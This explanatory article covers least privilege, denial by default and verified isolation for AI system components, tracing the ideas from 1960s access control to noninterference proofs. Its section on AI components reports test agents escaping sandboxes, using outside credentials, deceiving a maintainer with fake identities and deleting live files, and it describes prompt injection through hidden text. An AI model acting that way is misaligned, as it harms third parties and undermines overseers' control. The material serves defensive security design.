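# Least privilege by default for AI system components: service accounts and verified isolation

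## What privileges, service accounts and isolation boundaries are

Least privilege is the computer security rule that every person and program in a system should hold only the permissions its purpose requires, for only as long as it needs them. It goes together with denial by default, which means the system refuses any request that no policy explicitly allows. Computer scientists worked out both rules in the 1960s and 1970s for machines that many people shared. Companies now apply them to the parts of AI systems, some of which read text from strangers and act on it.

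For example, a company's document assistant that answers employees' questions about contracts and drafts letters might have five components. An inference server runs the language model, which generates text in response to text. A retrieval index holds a searchable copy of company documents and supplies the model with relevant passages. A tool runner carries out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file or sending an email. At night, a training job adjusts the model using examples of good answers, and a weight store keeps the resulting weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model.

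A principal is anything an administrator can grant permissions to. Employees are principals, and so is each of the five parts. A permission allows an action, such as reading or deleting, on a resource, such as a folder. The weight store is both a principal and a resource, because other parts read from it and write to it. A principal proves its identity or exercises a permission by presenting a credential, which is a token, key or certificate. The policy is the set of rules about who may do what.

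A service account is an identity that belongs to a program and not to a person, with its own permissions. Without one, the tool runner might borrow the account of the engineer who installed it, along with the engineer's access to everything else. Or all five parts might share a single account, which would then have to hold the sum of what the five need. With separate accounts the administrator can fit each set of permissions to a job:

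| Part | What its account may do | Examples of what it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Read the current weights; query the retrieval index | Change the weights; open the document folders |
| Retrieval index | Read the contracts and letters folders; write its own index | Read the weights; send email |
| Tool runner | Open and draft documents for the employee who asked; send email inside the company | Read the weights; delete documents |
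| Training job | Read approved examples; save a new version of the weights | Reach the internet; replace the version in use |
| Weight store | Keep files and an access log | Open a connection to any other part |

Real systems rarely grant only the permissions that are needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. The other 99% looks like over-privilege, but a permission can go unused for months and still be needed in an emergency.

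### The access decision

Whenever a principal attempts something, a piece of software called an authorizer has to answer yes or no. In its simplest form the authorizer is a function:

decide(principal, action, resource) → Allow or Deny

For the assistant, decide(inference server, read, current weights) gives Allow, and decide(tool runner, read, current weights) gives Deny. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon's cloud division, adds a fourth input for the context of the request, which could include the time of day. It has two kinds of policy, permit and forbid. The authorizer tests every policy against the request and then works down three rules:

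1. If any forbid policy applies, the answer is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit policy applies, the answer is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the answer is Deny.

In the documentation's worked example, a user named Jane asks to view a photo. One policy permits her to take any action on that photo. But the photo is tagged "Private", and another policy forbids anyone except the owner from viewing private photos, so Jane gets Deny. If neither policy existed, she would still get Deny under rule 3, denial by default.

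Now suppose the company adds a payroll folder and the administrator forgets to write a rule for it. With five service accounts and three actions (read, write, delete), the folder creates fifteen new possible requests. If the rules list allowed actions, all fifteen requests get Deny. Somebody in the payroll office soon complains that the assistant cannot find a form, and the administrator adds the rule. If the rules list forbidden actions instead, every request gets Allow. The retrieval index copies the salaries that night, and any employee who asks the right question can read them, but nobody complains because nothing has stopped working.

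Denial by default protects against missing rules, but not against a rule that is too broad. AWS, the Amazon division behind the language, gives the example of a policy that lets Jane's friends view the photos in her "trips" album, which also covers any photo she adds later. Similarly, if the administrator had let the retrieval index read "all documents" instead of naming two folders, the index could have read the payroll folder from the day that folder was created.

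When a policy produces an error, Cedar skips it. Skipping a faulty permit policy can only reduce access, but skipping a faulty forbid policy can allow a request that the policy should have blocked. Cedar's designers considered returning Deny on any error but decided against it, because adding one faulty policy to an application with 100 working ones might make it refuse every request. The authorizer reports which policies failed, so an application can still refuse the request when there is an error.

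### Policy and enforcement

A correct policy is not enough, because the tool runner may have to execute code that the model has just written. If that code is hostile, it may try to open files without going through the authorizer. If it can read the inference server's memory, it can copy the server's credential and make requests in the server's name. The authorizer will allow these requests because it identifies the caller only by the credential.

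Preventing this requires an isolation boundary, a mechanism that stops code on one side from reading or changing what is on the other. An operating system maintains these boundaries between the programs it runs. A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart, so it can give the tool runner a virtual machine of its own. The policy has to grant the right permissions, and the boundary has to stop code from getting around the policy.

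In July 2026, privileges were too broad at one organisation and an isolation boundary failed at another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI systems a hacking challenge on a simulated network and gave them open internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, none of them tried to break out of the virtual machines or attack the institute's own systems. Yet in 10 of 122 runs they used their internet access to act against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. The isolation boundary held, but the access was much wider than downloading tools required. At OpenAI, the boundary itself failed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that models under test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised another company's systems.

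Even with a sound boundary, a list of permissions can understate what a principal is able to do. The inference server in the example has no permission to open the document folders, but it can query the retrieval index, which holds copies of their contents. Those copies fall within the server's effective authority, meaning everything it can cause to happen, directly or through other components it can reach. If an employee with no access to a contract asks about it, and the index answers using its own wider access, the index has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

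### The trusted computing base and formal verification

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold. For the property "the tool runner cannot read the weights", it includes the processor, the hypervisor, the authorizer and whatever service issues credentials. A bug in any of these could expose the weights, whereas a bug in a tool that formats letters could not, as long as the others work. Engineers therefore try to keep the base small enough to examine. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a language model fits badly into this base, because the same prompt can produce different outputs and nobody can prove that the model will always apply a policy correctly. If a model acting as guard blocked 99% of improper requests, an attacker would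 look for the other 1%. They suspect that provable defences may be impossible when they rely on a model, which is a good reason to let the model propose actions and have ordinary software decide whether to allow them.

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a mathematical description of a system meets a stated specification. For example, a specification for the three rules above might be that, for every set of policies and every request, the answer is Deny if no permit policy applies. To prove this, we check each rule. Rule 1 can only give Deny. Rule 2 doesn't apply because it needs a permit policy that applies, and there is none. Rule 3 gives Deny. The proof covers every case, including requests nobody would have thought to test. It doesn't show that the running code matches the description, that the processor executes the code faithfully, or that the administrator wrote the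 permit policies they meant to write. The specification for an isolation boundary takes more work to write. A common choice is noninterference, the property that nothing done on one side changes what the other side can observe.

### Why AI components sharpen the problem

An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. In the document assistant, the inference server and the tool runner together form an agent. Deciding what an agent should be allowed to do is harder than for an ordinary program. As Christodorescu and colleagues observe, a phone app has a developer who can list the permissions it needs, and code that an analyst can check against the list, whereas an agent has a request in plain language. An agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, needs to open that page and write in one box. If it is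 then asked to summarise the issue, it no longer needs to write on the page.

It can also be unclear whose permission counts. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that the user who made the request, the model that picks the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be different. Authentication establishes which agent is calling, while authorization determines whether this call is allowed for this user and this task. They argue for checking authorization at every tool call instead of once when the agent starts.

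An agent can do damage without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays a developer's account of an AI coding agent that was told to work on copies and leave the originals alone. While clearing out an old test folder, the agent did not recognise that 614 of the folders inside were pointers to the live files, so it followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

Prompt injection does involve an attacker. It consists of instructions hidden in content an agent reads, which the agent then follows. A supplier's letter to the company might contain, in white type on a white page, a line telling the assistant to email out every contract it can find. Susceptibility varies enormously. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan in which 15 kinds of attack compromised the weakest model with a probability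 of 94.3% and the strongest with 2.3%. Even the lower figure is uncomfortable for a system that reads thousands of documents: if each attempt had a 2.3% chance, independently of the others, a hundred attempts would give an attacker about a 90% chance of at least one success. (Real attempts on one model are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection can be completely fixed. Its *prompt injection is not sql injection* describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends reducing the risk and impact of attacks. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the agency's advice includes setting fixed, non-AI limits on what a model can do and giving it no more privilege than the party it is dealing with. So while the assistant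 reads the supplier's letter, it should be able to do no more than the supplier could.

The third source of trouble is the means an agent chooses. In the most serious of the AISI runs, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone; it was trying to finish the challenge. Newer models may do less of this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), most of them solvable only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier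 models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

Privilege also matters in routine tasks. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with three modest tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. Six models chose a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of tasks. Tool failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool 5 times at the outset, 13 times after trying one modest tool and 35 times after trying two, although the errors had nothing to do with privilege. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tasks in full, which is to change an employee's manager. The ordinary personnel form makes the change with checks and an audit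 log, while a direct write to the employee database skips both. Labelling each tool with its privilege level and telling the agent to prefer the lowest raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1% in the best case. An agent without permission to write to the database could not make the direct change at all, but it would have to wait whenever the form was out of order.

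Withholding a permission protects against errors, prompt injection and bad choices alike because the access decision does not depend on motive. The coding agent's deletions would have failed if it had had read-only access to the live files. An assistant that cannot email anyone outside the company cannot email contracts to a thief, however persuasive the hidden text. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this protection should last as agents grow more capable, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received. That is true only while the agent cannot get the same credential elsewhere, and a more capable agent is better at searching for it. Withholding some permissions also does not prevent misuse of those the administrator did grant. After its incident, AISI began building finer network controls into its simulated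 networks, and it now requires a justification before any test gets internet access.

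## 1965 to 1988: denial by default, least privilege and their early limits

By the mid-1960s some large computers served many people at once. American Airlines ticket agents in different offices used one central passenger file, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on a single machine from separate consoles. The researchers' programs shared the machine's memory, so a mistake in one could destroy another person's work.

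Dennis and Van Horn (1965), in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, proposed that a computer running several programs should deny each program access to memory and other objects unless someone had authorized it. Each running program would have a list of entries, called capabilities, for the objects it could access. A capability pointed to one object, such as a block of memory, and specified whether the program could read, write or execute it. It also recorded whether the program owned the object, because an owner could delete the object or give others access to it. A program referred to a block of memory by the position of its capability in the list, so it could not refer to a block that wasn't listed.

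### The access matrix

Six years later, Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described a table general enough to cover almost every protection scheme then in use. This access matrix has a row for each principal and a column for each resource, and each cell lists what that principal may do with that resource. Here is a small one for a computer whose customers pay to use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run:

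| | Alice's output file | Statistics file | Billing file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read, write | | |
| Compiler | | write | write |
| Accounts clerk | | read | read, write |

An empty cell means denial. Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so storing the whole table would be wasteful, and designers store either its columns or its rows instead.

A column becomes an access control list, which the system keeps with the resource. The billing file's list would allow the compiler to write and the accounts clerk to read and write. When a program tries to open the file, the system looks for the program's name on the list. A row becomes a set of capabilities, which the principal holds. The compiler would have one for writing to the statistics file and one for writing to the billing file.

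With access control lists, it is easy to find out who can change the billing file and to remove the clerk's access when the clerk leaves. But finding everything the compiler could damage means searching the list of every file on the machine. With capabilities, the compiler's permissions are all in one place, but there is no single list of who can use a given file. Least privilege limits what each program or user can access, but most systems since then have stored permissions by file.

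A capability system must stop programs from forging capabilities, and a system with lists must stop them from forging their identity. In Lampson's design, the system itself attaches the sender's identity to every message. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot change the 6389.

Lampson also gave rules for changing the matrix. The owner of a file may add permissions anywhere in that file's column. Other principals may pass on a permission only if it carries a mark called the copy flag. He pointed out that without the flag, nobody could stop a half-tested program from passing on all the access it had been given.

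### Eight principles

A few years of experience with these mechanisms had been discouraging. Testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems, and every attempt had shown that users could write programs to obtain information without authorization. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, attributed the difficulty to the need to prevent all unauthorized use, since showing that a system does so requires anticipating every possible threat. Because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, they proposed eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious.

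Least privilege is one of them. The main reason they gave for it was to limit damage from accidents and errors, more than from attacks. They added that when fewer programs hold a privilege, those programs can interact badly in fewer ways, and there are fewer to audit after someone has misused it. In the matrix above, the compiler needs to record statistics but doesn't need access to bills, so an administrator following the principle would empty the compiler's cell for bills.

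Saltzer and Schroeder called denial by default "fail-safe defaults" and credited the principle to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. They put it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argued that a cautious designer should have to justify each access, not each refusal, and that the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, which are safer if access is denied by default. They also argued that a fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to deny access to someone who should have it, and that person soon complains, whereas a fault in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in. The second kind of fault can go unnoticed because people doing their ordinary work don't try to use access they shouldn't have. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to apply the principle inside the mechanism as well as in the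 rules people see. Cedar skips a faulty forbid policy, which is the kind of exception they had in mind.

The argument about mistakes is good, but it assumes that somebody will attempt the refused action soon. If an administrator forgets to grant permission to restore backups, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone needs them after a fire. Relying on refusals to reveal mistakes also works against least privilege. Nobody complains about a rule that grants too much, so administrators hear only about missing permissions and tend to accumulate surplus ones over the years.

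Economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design small and simple, rests on the same observation about ordinary use. Normal work never uses improper access paths, so running a system for years does not reveal them. To find them, someone has to inspect the software line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it. Engineers still give this reason for keeping a trusted computing base small.

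Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. If an accounts clerk loses access at noon, a result saved at eleven must be discarded. If the clerk has the file open at the time, cutting off access at once may ruin legitimate work, while waiting may expose information the owner has just realised is sensitive.

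Psychological acceptability means that protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly without thinking about it, and that its rules should match their own idea of what they want to protect. In practice, this conflicts with least privilege, because an administrator who has to specify five hundred exact permissions may well give up and write "all documents".

The remaining three principles are that security should not depend on keeping the design secret, that important actions should need two separate keys, and that users should share as few mechanisms as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of any of the eight as a warning to review that part of the design, not as the breach of an absolute rule.

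### Can a permission leak?

They also asked whether there was any way that O'Hara could access file X. Checking O'Hara's cell of the matrix is not enough to answer this, because O'Hara might be able to change who has access to the file, or who may change that access, and so on.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this into mathematics. In their model a protection system consists of a finite set of rights, such as read and own, and a finite set of commands that alter the matrix. A command first tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of steps, each of which enters a right, deletes a right, or creates or destroys a principal or an object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file confer the right to read it:

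> if *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *read* into (friend, file)

A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a matrix cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many leaks, such as sharing a file, are harmless, so the paper recommends removing from the matrix anyone who could pass on the right but whom the owner trusts not to, then testing whether anyone else could leak it.

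They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every protection system and every starting matrix, whether a given right can leak. The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is always over one cell and in one of a finite number of states. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head, replaces it, moves the head one cell left or right, and changes state. Logicians had known since the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

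Suppose the tape reads W X Y Z, with the head over the X in state q. The matrix represents each cell of the tape by a principal and treats the symbols and states as rights:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Each principal holds its symbol as a right over itself, and owns the next principal, which keeps the cells in order. Now suppose the machine has the rule "in state q, reading X: write Y, move left, go into state p". The corresponding command is:

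> if *own* is in (s, s′), and *q* and *X* are in (s′, s′), then delete *q* and *X* from (s′, s′), enter *Y* into (s′, s′), and enter *p* into (s, s)

With s1 as s and s2 as s′, the command leaves s1 holding W and p, and s2 holding Y, which matches the machine after one step. If the head moves beyond the last cell, another command creates a new principal to extend the tape. At most one command can apply at any moment, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The final state is also a right, and it enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore always determine whether a Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. Harrison and colleagues add that there is even a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can detect leaks from every starting matrix.

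The theorem doesn't affect the ordinary access decision. Whether the compiler may write to the billing file now takes one look at one cell. The theorem concerns what the matrix could become, and the answer depends on how freely principals can change it. Several restricted kinds of system do have an algorithm:

- **One step per command.** Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is decidable if each command performs only a single step. They called such systems mono-operational and admitted that they were not very realistic, since a program could not create a file and become its owner in one command. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that part of the original analysis wrongly treated rights in these systems as if they only accumulated, and supplied a corrected proof.
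- **No creation.** Without commands that create principals or objects, there are only finitely many matrices to examine. There can be a great many, however, and the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. For the same reason, it is little comfort that every real computer has finite storage.
- **The take-grant model.** Here a principal can acquire permissions only by taking them from, or receiving them from, a principal to which it is already connected in the right way. As O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, recounts, Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed in 1976 that the time needed to decide the question in their system grows only in proportion to the system's size.
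- **Creation that never adds power.** A reading list, *The safety problem in access control*, includes Ravi Sandhu's 1988 analysis of "acyclic attenuating" schemes. In these a newly created principal gets no more than its creator had, and kinds of principal cannot create one another in a circle.

This makes the rules for passing on permissions as important as the permissions themselves. If only a trusted administrator can add permissions, the analysis is trivial, because once the administrator is removed from the matrix, nothing that remains can cause a leak. But then every delegation has to wait for the administrator. A system in which programs create other programs and pass permissions to them is more convenient, and its designer should choose rules from a class that someone knows how to analyse. Harrison and colleagues did not think their result should discourage people trying to verify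 operating systems. It meant that those people had to work on restricted or individual cases, which Harrison and colleagues assumed they already knew.

### The confinement problem

A program can leak information even if no permission ever leaks. Suppose Alice runs a stranger's tax program on her income figures. The program must read the figures to calculate her tax, but it could also pass them to its owner. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to prevent this. A wrong calculation would leave evidence in the result, but a leak would usually leave no sign.

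Some of the routes Lampson listed are obvious. The program could save the figures in a file that its owner can read, send the owner a message, or hide a few digits in the bill, which the owner has to receive. Other routes are less obvious. On a system that refuses to open a file already in use, the program can hold a file open to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, and another program can read the signal by repeatedly trying to open the file. The program can also alternate heavy computation with pauses, so that an accomplice on the same machine can read the message from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called routes of this last kind covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information.

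Forbidding the program to call any other program, including the operating system, would confine it, but hardly any program could run that way. Lampson instead proposed that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. The customer would determine what goes into the bill from published prices, and the owner could decline the job. The operating system would make the program's visible behaviour match what the customer had specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk reads.

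Lampson acknowledged that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close the file and billing routes with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Later work on separation kernels would need a definition of isolation that accounted for such channels.

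### The confused deputy

The matrix shown earlier simplifies one that caused trouble in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy calls his account of it "a nearly true story".

1. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The engineers had the compiler record which features of the programming language customers used, in a file called (SYSX)STAT.
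2. To let it write there, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.
4. Customers could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output, which helps a programmer to find errors. One customer gave the name (SYSX)BILL.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system saw that the compiler had its license and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

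The customer never acquired permission to write to the billing file, so by Harrison and colleagues' definition, nothing leaked. The compiler used its own legitimately granted permission on the customer's behalf.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers later added the license.

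Least privilege would have helped, because the compiler could write to every file in SYSX but needed only the statistics file. With permission for that file alone, it could not have destroyed the billing records. But a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT and destroyed the statistics. A program that acts for other people can misuse any permission it has, however few it has.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its license and the customer who ran it, with no way to state which it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two. Some applications soon turned out to need more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

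His preferred remedy was capabilities. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use it only for statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the destination file instead of its name. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so could not send the output there. A capability both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it, so the compiler cannot use its own permission to write to a file the customer chose.

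Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, named the underlying fault "ambient authority", meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through, so that nobody chooses a key. For example, a program on the Unix operating system asks to open a file by name, and the system grants the request if any permission the program has is sufficient.

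### The dispute over lists and capabilities

Lists and capabilities can store the same matrix, yet capabilities can prevent an attack that lists allow. Miller and colleagues argue that the matrix is only a snapshot, and that the two kinds of system differ in how principals refer to resources and how permissions change. A list has to name its principals, which is manageable for a few hundred employees but not for programs that start and stop every second. Systems with lists therefore usually give every program the full permissions of the person who runs it. Some administrators create a separate account for a program, as they now do with service accounts. Two copies of that program running for two customers still share the same permissions, whereas a capability system can give each copy its own.

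Critics had long objected that nobody could take a capability back or stop it from spreading. Miller and colleagues reply to the first objection that Alice can give Bob a capability for a small program that forwards his requests to a file, rather than a capability for the file itself. To end his access, she tells the program to stop forwarding.

W. E. Boebert raised the objection about spreading in 1984. Suppose Alice has low clearance and may write to a public file, while Bob has high clearance and may read secret and public files but write only to secret ones. Alice stores her capability for writing to the public file inside that file. Bob reads it and can now copy secrets into the public file. Miller and colleagues agree that this attack works if a capability is just a string of bits, but most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so permission to read data does not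 let Bob obtain a capability. Many current credentials are strings of characters, so Boebert's objection applies to them unless something else restricts their use.

Defenders of access control lists also have a case. In a 2015 exchange on a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter gave the example of a file that only people working in Area 51 may open. With a list, the system can attach this test to the file and apply it whenever somebody tries to open it, whereas with capabilities someone apparently has to find everybody who works there, give each of them a capability, and take it back when they change jobs. Laurie (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, replied that a trusted program could hold the capabilities and decide on each request. Leichter had already said this would be pretty much equivalent to a list, and Laurie didn't dispute it. Leichter also complained that Miller and colleagues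 allowed capability systems clever extensions but compared them with lists in their plainest form.

Peter Gutmann (2015), in a post headed *Capability Myths Demolished*, argued more harshly that one can demolish any myth with carefully chosen examples and solutions that need not work in practice. Bill Frantz (2015) replied under the same heading that people had built working capability systems in the 1970s, and that the paper's model contained no extensions to them. Frantz is right that such systems worked, but Gutmann's doubt about wide deployment is harder to answer by pointing to a few specialised machines.

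Mathematical work has since supported part of Hardy's claim. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, defined both mechanisms for a small programming language and proved that they differ. Every program that can run under their capability rules can also run under their access control rules, but not the reverse. Capabilities stop the attack on the compiler but not every confused deputy attack, because an attacker can influence which resource a program uses without naming it. Suppose the compiler properly holds capabilities for two of its own files and uses a number from the customer to decide which one to overwrite. The customer can then choose the file without supplying its name or a capability. An agent that decides what to delete after reading a stranger's letter is exposed in the same way.

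Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities could rule out all confused deputy attacks only if programs were restricted so severely that the language became useless for almost all practical purposes. Their alternative tracks provenance, meaning where each value came from and what influenced it, so the system can block a write when an outsider's data determined its target. They proved that this prevents confused deputy attacks with fewer restrictions on programs.

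## 1981 to 2021: defining isolation and proving it for kernels and hypervisors

Every access rule depends on software to enforce it, especially the kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. One mistake in the kernel can let a program read or change anything on the machine. In the late 1970s, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to prove mathematically that a kernel was secure. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report that after five person-years the group had finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs. The group had also simplified the kernel for the sake of the proofs, which made it about ten times slower.

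### The separation kernel

Part of the difficulty was that kernels did too much. Many military kernels enforced a machine-wide rule that information could flow from a lower classification to a higher one but never back. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, used a printing program to show the problem with this rule. The program has to read everyone's files, so it runs at the highest classification. Once it has printed an unclassified file, it should delete the copy, but unclassified users could notice the deletion, so the kernel forbids it. Designers therefore exempted the printing program from the rule. Each exempt program then had to be verified too, and nobody had worked out what a proof about it should show.

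Rushby suggested starting from a system in which the problem doesn't arise. Every component has its own computer in its own box, and only the necessary wires connect the boxes. The printer's computer and the file server's computer can then follow different rules, each suited to its job. Since a computer for each component is expensive, Rushby proposed running them all on one machine under a small kernel, which he called a separation kernel. To each component, the shared machine is indistinguishable from a computer of its own. The kernel keeps the components apart and carries messages only where wires would have connected the boxes, and it contains no rules about classifications.

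Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had already built one. It ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and used about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Each partition had a fixed piece of memory and ran until it yielded the processor, so the kernel needed almost no scheduling code. Some devices can write directly to memory, bypassing the processor's memory protection. Other kernels therefore supervised all input and output, but this one banned direct memory access. A partition could still fail to yield the processor, but Rushby considered that a reliability problem because the whole machine served a single purpose.

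A separation kernel has to allow some channels and no others, which is awkward to prove. Rushby's solution was to cut the permitted channels first. For example, if two partitions communicated through a shared mailbox X, he replaced it with two mailboxes, X1 for the sender to write to and X2 for the receiver to read from. If the partitions can then be proved completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

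### Noninterference

This still leaves the question of what "completely isolated" means. A list of who may open which file doesn't settle it, because of the covert channels that Lampson had described. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined isolation by what a user can observe. They treated a system as a machine with a set of states. Users issue commands, each command may move the machine to a new state, and each state determines an output for each user, such as the contents of a screen. Write out(w, B) for what B sees after a sequence of commands w, and purge_A(w) for the same sequence with all of A's commands deleted. Then A does not interfere with B if

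> out(w, B) = out(purge_A(w), B) for every sequence w

In words, B always sees exactly what B would have seen if A had never done anything. The definition extends to groups of users and to particular commands, and a security policy is a set of such statements. Suppose, for example, that nobody can interfere with B by creating, changing or deleting a certain file. If the file did not exist at the start, B must always get the answer that it doesn't exist, whatever the others have done.

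Suppose a hypervisor runs two virtual machines, A and B, and gives out ticket numbers from one shared counter that starts at 0. The command *next* adds one to the counter and shows the result to the machine that issued the command. If A issues *next* and then B does, B sees 2. Without A's command, B would see 1, so A interferes with B.

The counter is therefore a covert channel. A program in A can take a ticket to signal 1 or do nothing to signal 0, and a cooperating program in B can read the signal from its own ticket numbers.

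To repair the design, the hypervisor keeps a separate counter for each machine, a for A and b for B, and shows each machine only its own:

| Sequence of *next* commands | Shared counter: B sees | Same, with A's commands deleted | Separate counters: B sees | Same, with A's commands deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, A, B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Checking two sequences proves nothing about the others, so we need an argument that covers them all. We run the full sequence on one copy of the hypervisor and the purged sequence on another, and compare b after each step. At the start, b is 0 in both copies. When A issues a command, the first copy changes a but not b, and the second copy skips the command, so the two values of b stay equal. When B issues a command, both copies add one to b, so the values stay equal again. B sees only b, so B's output is the same in both copies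 however long the sequence is. The same argument with A and B swapped proves that B does not interfere with A.

After the repair, both machines have a ticket number 1, so any program that needs a unique number has to add the name of the machine. The model contains no clock, so the proof doesn't rule out A signaling to B by keeping the hypervisor busy.

Real proofs follow the same pattern. Goguen and Meseguer later showed how to reduce noninterference to two facts about single steps. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes this technique, called unwinding. The first fact is that a step by A leaves everything B can see unchanged. The second is that if two states look the same to B, they still look the same to B after the same step. Rushby's 1981 method for verifying separation kernels already contained similar conditions, along with others for devices and interrupts. It required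 an operation by one partition to have the same effect as it would on a private machine and to change nothing the other partitions could see.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), a conference about a verified kernel, defines three properties that together isolate applications. Confidentiality means an application cannot learn information without authorization, integrity means it cannot modify data without authorization, and availability means it cannot interfere with another application's access to resources.

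Noninterference from A to B protects confidentiality by keeping A's secrets from B, and integrity by keeping A from corrupting anything B sees. It does not guarantee availability. A hypervisor that ignores every command and always displays 0 satisfies the formula, because B's output never depends on A, but it is useless to both machines. A customer who rents a virtual machine wants to know that it will get memory and processor time, and that nobody else can read it.

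### Permitted declassification

Complete isolation is also too strict for most systems, which exist partly to pass information on. Rushby's example was a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they enter a public network. A "red" component handles the readable text, a "black" component handles the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. But the network needs some information in readable form, such as the address, so a second channel goes around the encryption unit. The red software is too complicated to verify and might send whole messages down this channel. A small program called a censor therefore checks that everything sent through the channel looks like an address or other legitimate control information.

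This device fails plain noninterference because what black receives depends on what red sends. It needs a policy that lets red influence the encryption unit and the censor, and lets each of these influence black, but doesn't let red influence black directly. Researchers call such a policy intransitive because permission to pass information from red to the censor and from the censor to black does not imply permission to pass it directly from red to black. Goguen and Meseguer's definition can express this policy by naming the commands through which two groups may communicate and requiring noninterference for all others.

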